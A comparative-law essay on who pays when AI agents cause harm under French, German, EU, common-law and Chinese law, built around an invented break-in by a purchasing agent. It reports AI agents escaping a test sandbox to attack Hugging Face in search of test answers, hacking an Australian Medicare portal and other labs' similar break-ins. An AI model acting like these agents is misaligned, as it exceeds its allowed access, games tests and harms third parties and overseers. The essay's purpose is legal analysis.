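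Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes people liable for harm done by things in their keeping (*garde*). The drafters of 1804 probably meant the phrase only to introduce specific rules on animals and collapsing buildings. But machines later began to injure workers who could not prove that anyone was at fault. In 1896 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, used the phrase to hold a tugboat's owner liable for a mechanic's death in a boiler explosion. In *Jand'heur* (1930), where a lorry had knocked down a girl, the court confirmed that keepers cannot escape liability by proving that they took care.

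A keeper can avoid liability by proving force majeure, an outside event that it could neither foresee nor prevent. A flaw in the thing itself does not qualify. The trading company in the invented accident would therefore gain little by showing that its purchasing agent had departed from its instructions, because the departure came from the agent itself.

The meaning of "keeping" dates from the *Franck* case of 1941. A thief had stolen a doctor's car and killed a postman with it. The court held that the doctor was no longer the car's keeper because he had lost its use, direction and control. French courts still apply these three criteria and presume that the owner is the keeper.

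A deployer clearly uses its AI agent. It also has some control, since it decides which accounts and tools the agent can reach and can shut it down. Direction is more doubtful, because the deployer sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps. But French courts have not required much direction. In 1984 the Cour de cassation treated a three-year-old as the keeper of a stick that had blinded a playmate in one eye. The Code also makes an animal's owner liable even after the animal has escaped. The doctor in *Franck* avoided liability because somebody else had taken over the car, not merely because he had lost control of it. By the same reasoning, a deployer would probably remain the keeper of an agent that departed from its instructions, unless a hacker or another company had taken it over.

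The developer could also be a keeper. In a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders, the Cour de cassation opened the way to separating a thing's structure from its behaviour, so that a manufacturer might be liable for harm caused by a cylinder's internal structure while someone else was handling it. This distinction suits AI agents because the deployer decides what the agent works on, while the developer trains the model and can change it. However, French courts now generally require victims to sue a producer under product liability law when their complaint is really about a safety defect.

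It is also uncertain whether software is a "thing". Article 1242 does not say that a thing must be physical, but courts have mostly applied it to physical objects. In 2017 the justice ministry published a draft reform that would have limited the article to physical things, but Parliament has not adopted it. A victim could argue that the relevant thing is the computer running the agent, but that computer often belongs to a cloud company.

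If the court rejects these arguments, the victim can still rely on article 1240, which requires anyone whose fault harms another person to compensate that person. The victim must then prove that the company was careless, for example by showing that it gave the agent access the agent did not need.

### Germany: a list of protected interests

Article 1240 applies to every kind of harm, while Section 823 of the German Civil Code lists the interests it protects: life, body, health, freedom, property and any "other right". The list does not include money as such. The claimant must show that the defendant intentionally or carelessly infringed one of the listed interests.

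Two disputes over interrupted supplies show the difference. In 1958 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a factory's claim for lost production after a digger cut a power cable. In 1970 the Cour de cassation allowed a French factory to recover for lost production after a contractor broke the pipe that supplied its gas. The German rule can produce odd results. In 1964 the Federal Court of Justice compensated a hatchery for eggs that spoiled in its incubator during a power cut, because the eggs were property.

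German lawyers hotly dispute whether section 823 protects data, according to *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (Wagner, 2026), a statement to the legal affairs committee of the German parliament (the Bundestag). Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, thinks the section should protect data. A person whose data was on their own computer has an easier case, because deleting files can count as damage to the disk. Someone who kept the same files with a cloud service can't make that argument, because they don't own the disk.

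The wholesaler would have two arguments. The first is that German courts count an established business as an "other right", but only against interference directed at the business itself. The digger's interference with the cable did not meet that test because the cable could have supplied anyone. An agent that breaks into the wholesaler's ordering system comes closer to meeting it.

The second argument relies on a 1970 case in which a canal wall collapsed and trapped a vessel for months. Although the vessel was undamaged, the Federal Court of Justice treated this as an infringement of property because the owner could not use it. The court awarded no compensation for vessels that the collapse had only kept out. If the agent made the wholesaler's servers completely unusable for a long time, the wholesaler could compare them to the trapped vessel. A shorter stoppage of one program would probably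 not be enough. Both arguments also require the company to have been careless.

Section 826 covers pure economic loss, but only if the defendant harmed someone intentionally and in a way that offends good morals. A company might be liable if it watched its agent break into other systems and let it continue because the results were profitable, but the trading company had told its agent not to break in.

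### Helpers and animals

Some German scholars would fill these gaps by applying the German Civil Code's rules on helpers and animals to software by analogy. Section 831 makes an employer liable when a helper unlawfully harms someone while doing the job. The employer avoids liability by proving that it selected and supervised the helper carefully, or that the harm would have happened even with such care. French employers have no such defence, but the French rule on employees also applies only to people.

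The main argument for extending section 831 is that a company should not be better off because it replaced a human buyer with an AI agent. The section also suits software in one respect, because it does not require the helper to have been at fault. Opponents answer that a helper must be a person, and that a court may use an analogy only to fill a gap the legislature did not intend. They see no such gap, because anyone who operates a dangerous machine already has duties of care under section 823.

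The choice between sections 823 and 831 matters less in practice than the dispute suggests. Under section 823 the victim normally has to prove that the deployer was careless. Section 831 would shift the burden of proof to the deployer, which would help victims because the deployer has the agent's logs and they do not. But a deployer that chose a well-tested agent, restricted its access and monitored it would not be liable under either section. Gunther Teubner's proposal to give agents partial legal capacity would remove that defence.

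Section 833 makes an animal's keeper strictly liable for death, injury and property damage. Like an animal, an AI agent acts by itself and can surprise its keeper. But keepers of domestic animals used for their work or business, such as farmers with cattle, can escape liability by proving proper care. A close analogy would therefore make a hobbyist strictly liable for an AI agent, but not a trading company. The Federal Court of Justice also considers new types of strict liability a matter for the legislature, so this analogy is the less likely of the two to succeed.

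Neither would help the wholesaler. Section 833 does not cover pure economic loss, and a claim under section 831 generally requires harm to an interest that the other sections protect.

### Software becomes a product

Lawyers disagreed about whether software by itself was a product under the EU's 1985 directive. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the question by including software in its definition of a product. The new rules cover products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, so the old rules still apply to the agents that broke into outside systems earlier that year. If a developer runs an agent online and changes it every few weeks, courts may have to decide when a version is different enough to count as a new product.

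Germany's bill to implement the directive, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), treats software the same whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside any business. If a company builds such software into an agent that it sells, the bill makes the company, not the volunteers who wrote the code, liable for the resulting defects.

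EU product liability rules do not treat information as a product. In the *Krone* case of 2021, a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper defective. Wagner concludes that a chatbot's maker would not be liable under the new rules for grossly wrong medical advice, even if it made someone ill. An AI agent that deletes files is different because the harm occurs without anyone having to follow its advice. Harder cases will include an agent that recommends a command which a human then approves without checking.

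### When the developer is abroad

The manufacturer is liable wherever it is based. For an AI agent, the manufacturer will normally be the developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also makes its importer and its authorised representative in the EU liable. If there is neither, the victim can claim from a fulfilment company, which stores, packs or dispatches the product. A distributor is liable if no responsible business in the EU can be found and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

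These rules suit physical goods better than cloud software. No company stores or packs an online agent, and a developer that sells directly to European customers may have no importer or distributor. The authorised representative is then the most promising defendant. The EU's AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose AI models to appoint a representative, who might also count as an authorised representative under the directive. Wagner warns that representatives often act for many foreign manufacturers and may not be able to pay large claims, and suggests compulsory insurance.

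A deployer does not become liable under the directive merely by using an agent. But a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a business that built its own agent from a rented model and other software might be liable. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies an agent without the developer's consent and then puts it into service. Changing a few settings would be unlikely to count as a substantial modification, but giving a customer service agent the power to run code on outside computers might.

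### Defects that appear after the sale

Under the old rules, a producer could avoid liability by showing that a defect had probably arisen after the product went on the market. The new rules largely remove this defence for software that stays under the manufacturer's control, which includes software the manufacturer can update. Since most developers can change their models at any time, few could claim that an agent had left their control. A developer can be liable for a bad update or for failing to supply one needed for safety. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective.

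Developers can still use the development risk defence if they prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. For a product still under the manufacturer's control, that knowledge includes what became known after the sale. Wagner knows of no German manufacturer that has used this defence successfully in forty years. After the break-ins of 2026, a developer could hardly use it for an agent that carried out similar break-ins.

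### Proving the defect

The victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Few people would expect a purchasing agent to destroy a stranger's data, but the developer might argue that the agent was reasonably safe and that the deployer gave it too much access. Courts will also have to decide whether to compare an agent with a careful human or with other agents. The directive provides only that a better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective.

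Victims will find it easier to get evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. For an AI agent, this could include test results, records of similar incidents and the log of its actions. The court can order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, and must protect trade secrets.

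Wagner points out that under the German bill the duty to disclose evidence applies only after the claimant has sued and only to the defendant. If a victim sues the developer but the deployer has the logs, the new rule does not require the deployer to hand them over. Wagner also wants a procedure in which only the judge and neutral experts would see trade secrets. This would make it harder for a developer to resist disclosure, although the victim could not check the evidence personally.

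The court must presume a defect in three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction causes the harm during foreseeable use.

If the claimant proves a defect and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

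These rules could matter more to victims of AI agents than the inclusion of software. Developers often cannot explain why a model took a particular action, so a victim would have little chance of identifying the exact flaw. But the victim must still show that a defect is likely, and an ordinary purchase that went badly would not be enough to show this.

### Losses that the directive does not cover

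Only natural persons can claim compensation. The rules cover death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Victims can also recover the financial losses that result from such harm, but not pure economic loss. They no longer have to bear the first 500 euros of property damage themselves.

The line between private and professional use can be arbitrary. In Wagner's example, a defective product causes a road accident involving a family car and a delivery van, and only the owner of the car can use the directive. The rule for data is even narrower, because an object qualifies even if its owner uses it partly for work, while data with any professional use might not. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in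 Vienna, asked the Bundestag to make clear that the main use should decide. Many people keep family photographs and invoices on the same laptop, so this could affect many claims.

Wagner doubts that member states may extend the rules to commercial property, because the directive prevents them from departing from its level of protection. Wendehorst thinks they may, citing *Moteurs Leroy Somer*, a 2009 Court of Justice judgment in a French case about a fire in a hospital's generator. The court held that the old directive did not prevent a country from applying the same type of liability to professional property. The new directive has a similar structure, so Wendehorst's reading seems better. Even such an extension, however, would not cover lost profit without property damage.

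### Transposition

An EU directive needs a national law to take effect between private parties. The Bundestag passed Germany's law on 8 October 2026 and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). On 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry draft, and its parliament had not received a government bill.

France also appears to be late. Kowalski (2026) presented a report on the directive to the Paris Bar in February, and Houlié, a member of parliament, asked the justice minister in *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853* how the government intended to transpose it. France appears not to have passed a law doing so by early December. Until it does, French courts must interpret the existing product liability articles, 1245 to 1245-17 of the Civil Code, in line with the directive as far as their wording allows. A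 court could perhaps treat private data as property under those articles, but would find it harder to read the new disclosure rules into them.

Germany's government chose to copy the directive as closely as possible. Its bill keeps the development risk defence, except for genetically modified organisms, and does not extend liability to commercial property. France's existing articles also allow that defence, except for products derived from the human body, but they cover commercial property. The directive lets countries keep their existing exceptions to the defence if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026.

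Wendehorst thinks Germany's minimal approach does little to protect business. Courts can still develop the fault liability of producers under section 823, as they did in 1968, when the Federal Court of Justice required a vaccine maker to prove that it was not at fault for the deaths of a farmer's chickens. They can now also draw on the safety duties in the AI Act.

### The private person's claim

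Suppose the purchasing agent in the invented accident went on the market after 8 December 2026 and both countries apply the directive. The private person would do best to sue the developer, which can pay the full 20,000 euros. If the data was private, the victim mainly has to prove that the agent was defective. The agent broke into other people's systems against its instructions, which a court could well regard as an obvious malfunction. Even if the developer proves that the trading company was also careless, the developer must still pay the victim in full, because another party's contribution to the harm does not reduce its liability.

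The amount is less certain in Germany. The bill lets the victim claim the cost of restoring the data, and Wagner believes this applies even if the victim never restores it. But German law lets a defendant pay only the value of what was lost if restoration would be disproportionately expensive. Private photographs have almost no market value, so the developer might try to pay much less than 20,000 euros. German law does not compensate for sentimental value in such cases, and Wagner expects most awards for private data to be small. French law is more generous. In 1962 the Cour de cassation upheld compensation for an owner's grief over the death of a racehorse, and a court might apply the same idea to family photographs.

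If the private person cannot prove a defect or collect from the developer, they could sue the trading company instead. A French court could hold the company liable as the agent's keeper without proof of fault. A German court could hold it liable only if it found that the company had been careless and that the data counted as property or another protected right. The company could pay this claim in full from its 50,000 euros if it owed the wholesaler nothing.

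### The wholesaler's claim

The wholesaler cannot claim under the directive because it is a company and has lost only profit. It must rely on national law, usually that of the country where the damage occurred. A French wholesaler could therefore benefit from French law even if the trading company were German, although where a purely financial loss occurred is often disputed.

In France, the wholesaler could sue the trading company as the agent's keeper. It would have to persuade the court that software is a thing, that the company kept it, and that the lost profit was certain and followed directly from the break-in. If the court did not accept that software is a thing, the wholesaler could still win by proving that the company was careless. If it won, it would receive only 50,000 of its 300,000 euros, even if the developer had already paid the private person. If the developer then claimed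 its 20,000 euros from the company on equal terms with the wholesaler, the wholesaler's share would fall to 46,875 euros.

The wholesaler could recover the full 300,000 euros only from the developer. Under article 1240, it would have to prove fault, for instance that the developer sold its agents without adequate safeguards despite knowing that they broke into systems. French law allows this, but the wholesaler could not rely on the directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions.

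In Germany, the wholesaler would probably recover nothing from either company. Besides carelessness, it would have to prove that the agent had directed its interference at the wholesaler's business or had made the servers unusable for long enough to infringe the wholesaler's property. The courts' power to ease the burden of proof would not solve that problem.

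## Common-law countries: attributing the agent's acts to a person or company

If a human buyer at the trading company had broken into the two systems, a common-law court could have held the company vicariously liable, even if the company had not been careless. Vicarious liability does not cover an AI agent, because the agent is not a legal person. Courts in England, the United States, Canada, Australia and Singapore therefore need another basis for holding the company liable, and most of those they have found depend on something the company itself did or failed to do.

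### The missing employee

An English court asks whether the wrongdoer was an employee, or someone in a similar position, and whether the wrong was closely connected with the work. An employee's disobedience does not by itself give the employer a defence. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the path of a rival's bus against written orders. His employer was still liable because he was doing his job, though badly. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a grudge rather than his employer's business. A buyer who hacks into a computer system to get stock is more like the bus driver.

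The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system does not bind the courts, but English judges have relied on the taskforce's earlier statement about cryptoassets. The result is the same under American agency law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers whose legal summaries courts often follow, wrote in 2006 that computer programs are tools of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

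A company that replaces a human buyer with software therefore moves from strict liability to fault liability. Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, proposed in 2023 that companies should answer for algorithms that they control and benefit from, much as they do for employees. A court could adopt this idea by analogy, but the UK Supreme Court has recently resisted widening vicarious liability even for the acts of humans, so a legislature is more likely to do it. Until then, some victims will have no one they can hold liable, which is the kind of gap that the Law Commission thought legal personality for AI might fill.

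### Negligence after the break-ins of 2026

The duty of care in negligence can extend to strangers. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped while their guards slept and then damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the government owed its owner a duty of care. A company that loses control of an AI agent is in a similar position.

An agent's unpredictability is a weak defence, because only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. Blycha and colleagues cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that burned a boy. The court found liability because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

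On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency, then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything.

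In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and that the attack lasted two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They also accessed five customer datasets.

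Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that models from Anthropic, Meta and Google carried out similar hacks. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed there, thinks only the first company this happened to could say it did not know. Similarly, the common law has traditionally held a dog's owner strictly liable for a bite if the owner knew the dog was dangerous. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a Harvard team's scheme based on this comparison. The scheme treats a low-risk system with a clear owner like a Pomeranian and a high-risk one like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner who can be liable. Courts do not yet apply the dog rule to software, so for now a company's knowledge only makes negligence easier to prove.

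The claimant still has to show what the company should have done differently, such as restricting the agent's access or checking its logs. Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself if such accidents seldom happen without it, as in *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), where a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The incidents may help defendants resist this inference. A deployer can argue that agents from several leading developers have broken into outside systems, so a break-in is weak evidence that a company that only used an agent was careless.

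### What followed in California and Australia

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, he argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing but disclosed only 27. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has added since.

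Bonta does not need to attribute the agents' acts to OpenAI, because both of his claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, concern the company's own conduct. He wants court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of profits, and penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each of the two defendants would owe 200,000 dollars in penalties, although courts can count violations in other ways. His claims would do little for a victim such as Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses from the attack.

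The Medicare breach does not appear to have led to a prosecution or civil claim by early December. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that an OpenAI executive, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australian parliamentarians in October. In November a journalist asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, but he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A civil claim would probably have been small, since the government's losses seem to have been mainly the cost of investigating and securing the portal.

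PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the official inquiry, criticised OpenAI's late and poorly directed warning and recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. Another suggestion was a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model does harm and the company that developed it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted the break-in, but the offence would not by itself compensate anyone. The government says it has accepted the review's recommendations and plans a dedicated regulator.

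### Product liability

In common-law countries, the rules on defective products also developed around physical goods. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented the EU's old product liability directive, so it remains unclear there whether software counts as a product. The Law Commission has been reviewing the Act since 2025. Australia's consumer law expressly counts computer software as goods, although a developer might argue that an agent running in the cloud is a service.

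As Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent*, American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, but they have begun to view AI systems as designed products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product claims over a chatbot her son had used before his suicide, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

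In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) finds that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products and that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, needs only targeted changes. For example, causation is hard to prove with AI agents, but it is also hard to prove in medical cases where a patient might have stayed ill under any treatment, and courts have found ways to handle those cases.

Herbosch's most useful suggestion is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In much of the United States, a claimant who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, while one who alleges a manufacturing defect need only show that the product departed from its intended design. Under Herbosch's approach, victims would not have to describe a better model. They would still have to identify a departure from the intended design, which is difficult because,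 although a developer can specify how strong a bolt should be, it may be impossible to say what data a general-purpose agent should have had. Herbosch also limited his article to AI that performs specific tasks, a description that fits the agents of 2026 poorly.

### The chatbot as part of the website

When an AI system gives someone false information, a court can treat the words as the company's own. The best-known example is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within that period. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot had linked to a page that set out this policy.

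Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and gave no reason. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean in effect that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". News reports often say that Air Canada made the separate-entity claim itself, but it was Rivers's reading of the airline's argument. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

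Rivers awarded 650.88 dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. Negligent misrepresentation requires carelessness, but Rivers had no evidence about how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot. He based his finding of negligence on the wrong answer and on the airline's failure to explain why customers should check one part of its website against another, which in practice is close to strict liability. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia and its decisions do not bind other courts, but the reasoning is simple enough for them to follow.

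A claimant can still lose even if the court treats the chatbot's answer as the company's own. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed Walters's defamation claim, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and OpenAI had warned users about errors. Moffatt won because it was reasonable to rely on the airline's chatbot. The private person and the wholesaler in the invented accident did not rely on anything the purchasing agent told them, so they cannot make this kind of claim.

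### A software company as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how a court could hold a software vendor liable even when its customer made the final decision. Workday sells tools that screen job applications. Derek Mobley alleges that they discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. US discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents, so he argued that Workday was an agent of the companies that had rejected him.

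In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin accepted this as plausible. She had dismissed an earlier version of the case, which treated Workday as an employment agency. This time, Proskauer reports, she found that employers had allegedly handed over their "traditional function of rejecting candidates". On this view, a spreadsheet is not an agent because nobody delegates responsibility to it. According to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024), Lin thought that distinguishing between human and software decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

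The agent in this reasoning is Workday, a company that can pay damages, not its software. Lin confirmed this under California law on 22 June 2026. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Workday had argued that its liability should depend on that of its customers. Lin held that it could be directly liable for its own part in the screening. A claimant would therefore not have to win against each employer first.

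In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In 2026, HR Dive reports, she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from this kind of indirect discrimination. On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the over-40 group and to refuse wider class claims, calling itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated, and *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the hearing date.

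*Mobley* would help a victim when the deployer has no money, because the vendor may well have some. But it depends on statutes that regulate hiring and mention agents. No comparable statute covers buying stock, and the trading company did not delegate any task to the developer that involved entering other people's computers.

### Whose knowledge and intention count

Some legal rules depend on what a person knew or meant. The leading case on applying such rules to software is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's highest court. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017 a fault cut off the exchange's price data, and its software began closing other customers' positions at whatever price was available. In thirteen trades, B2C2's program sold them about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, some 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades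 the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

A court can undo a contract if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had included a fallback price of ten bitcoin per ether in case market data ran out, but he had not been trying to exploit anyone's mistake, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance, a retired British judge, dissented. He asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and concluded that such a trader would have recognised an obvious error.

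The majority's method works for a program that always does the same thing in the same circumstances. An AI agent may choose a strategy that none of its programmers considered, so a court would learn little about the trade from their state of mind. Lord Mance's test suits AI agents better, because a judge can apply it to any transaction without examining how the software reached its decision.

Gervais and Nay would go further. They regard legal intention as a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a description of a mental state, and note that courts already attribute intentions to companies. American statutes recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review, and they read these statutes to mean that the decision to deploy the system supplies the necessary intention. Ordinary agency law offers a useful analogy for an AI agent that disobeys instructions. If a company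 leads a supplier to believe that its buyer has authority to order, the company must normally honour the order even if the buyer broke an instruction the supplier did not know about.

Break-ins are harder to attribute to a company because the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional or knowing access without authorisation. At a Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm said that reports of the summer's events would read like a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". But no employee told the agents to hack anyone, and Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not bring a charge under the present Act.

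The Act also lets anyone who loses at least 5,000 dollars in a year through a violation sue for compensation. The loss can include revenue lost because of an interruption of service, which is almost exactly what the wholesaler lost. If courts attributed the agent's purpose to its deployer, the wholesaler would have a claim that it lacks under the ordinary law of negligence.

Gervais and Nay argue that existing doctrines already do this kind of attribution. They are right about contracts but too optimistic about torts, because vicarious liability for employees still requires an employee. Nay also promotes Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies, but does not ask for the agent itself to be a person. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reach a similar position from Singapore. In the abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), they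 reject both personhood and the idea that AI systems are "mere tools". They would keep liability with humans and companies but vary it from fault liability through strict liability to prohibition, according to how transparent, supervised and predictable a system is. A court or legislature could then treat an unsupervised agent more severely than a spreadsheet, which neither the tool view nor *Moffatt* provides a way to do.

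### Statutes against blaming the machine

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create a new claim, so the victim must still prove carelessness or a defect, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another company. The trading company could therefore argue that it had supervised the agent properly, but not that the agent acted alone. According to Mills, a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

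Other states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, as Idaho did in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. All three laws also deny personhood to animals and natural features such as land or water. They prevent a developer from arguing that the AI agent is the person who should pay, but they do not specify who should pay instead.

Ohio's House Bill 469, from 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from owning property or serving as company directors or managers, and make an AI system's owner or user responsible for the harm it causes. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of Ohio's legislative session on 31 December 2026. Its ban on AI managers would conflict with Delaware's plan for companies directed by software, and courts would have to decide how far the ban applied to a Delaware company doing business in Ohio.

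### Lost profit and the invented accident

Common-law courts generally do not compensate pure economic loss in negligence cases. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The English Court of Appeal awarded 368 pounds for metal that spoiled in the furnace and 400 pounds for the lost profit on that metal. It refused 1,767 pounds for four more batches that the factory could not make while the power was off.

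The wholesaler's claim for 300,000 euros resembles the claim for those four batches. The wholesaler could argue that the cable belonged to someone else, whereas the agent entered the wholesaler's own system. This difference weakens the usual worry about unlimited claims, since only businesses whose systems an agent had entered could sue. But the system was undamaged, and an English court would probably refuse the claim even if both the trading company and the developer had been careless.

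The private person has a better chance. English law does not treat information as property, so, as in Germany, the claim is easier if the files were on the person's own disk. A 2025 statute allows English courts to recognise new kinds of digital property, but it was mainly meant for assets such as crypto-tokens. If the court accepts that there was property damage and that the trading company supervised its agent carelessly, the private person recovers the full 20,000 euros and the company keeps 30,000. If only the developer was careless, the developer pays the 20,000. If both took reasonable care, the private person gets nothing. For this accident, the English and German results are much closer to each other than either is to the French result.

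Other common-law courts are somewhat more flexible about lost profit. Australia's High Court has allowed such claims where the defendant knew that a particular business was at risk and the business could not protect itself. Singapore's courts apply the same test of duty to every type of loss, but still require a close relationship between the parties. A wholesaler that the trading company had never heard of would find it hard to recover its losses in either country. In 2019, however, California's Supreme Court denied compensation to businesses that had lost customers during a huge gas leak nearby.

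The American hacking statute offers the wholesaler its best chance of compensation. If a court attributed the agent's intention to the trading company, both victims could claim under the statute, and the private person would receive 3,125 of the company's 50,000 euros and the wholesaler 46,875. The wholesaler could not easily use the statute to reach the developer's larger assets, because the statute expressly excludes claims for negligent software design.

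## China: the Civil Code, the courts and AI agents

The Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, has ruled that a chatbot's promise did not bind the company that ran it, partly because an AI system is not a person under China's Civil Code. But the chatbot only produced text, so the judgment is of limited help to someone whose files an AI agent has deleted.

### Who can hold rights and duties

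The Civil Code recognises natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations. Unincorporated organisations, which include partnerships and businesses with a single owner, can also own property, make contracts and go to court in their own name. Chinese lawyers treat the list as closed, so an AI agent could be added only if the legislature changed the law. A company managed by an AI agent would be a legal person, but it would still need a human legal representative.

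Unlike a company's shareholders, the founders or investors of an unincorporated organisation must usually pay its debts if it runs out of money. A legislature that wanted AI agents to own money and appear in court could therefore model them on partnerships instead of companies, so that victims could claim first against the agent's money and then against its owner's.

The Code also treats an unborn child as able to inherit and receive gifts, provided it is born alive. So partial legal capacity, which Gunther Teubner proposes for software agents in Germany, would not be new to Chinese law either.

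### When someone must pay

Under the general rule in Article 1165 of the Code, anyone who through their own fault infringes another person's "civil rights and interests" and causes harm must pay compensation. This wording is broader than the German list of protected interests, but the victim normally has to prove fault.

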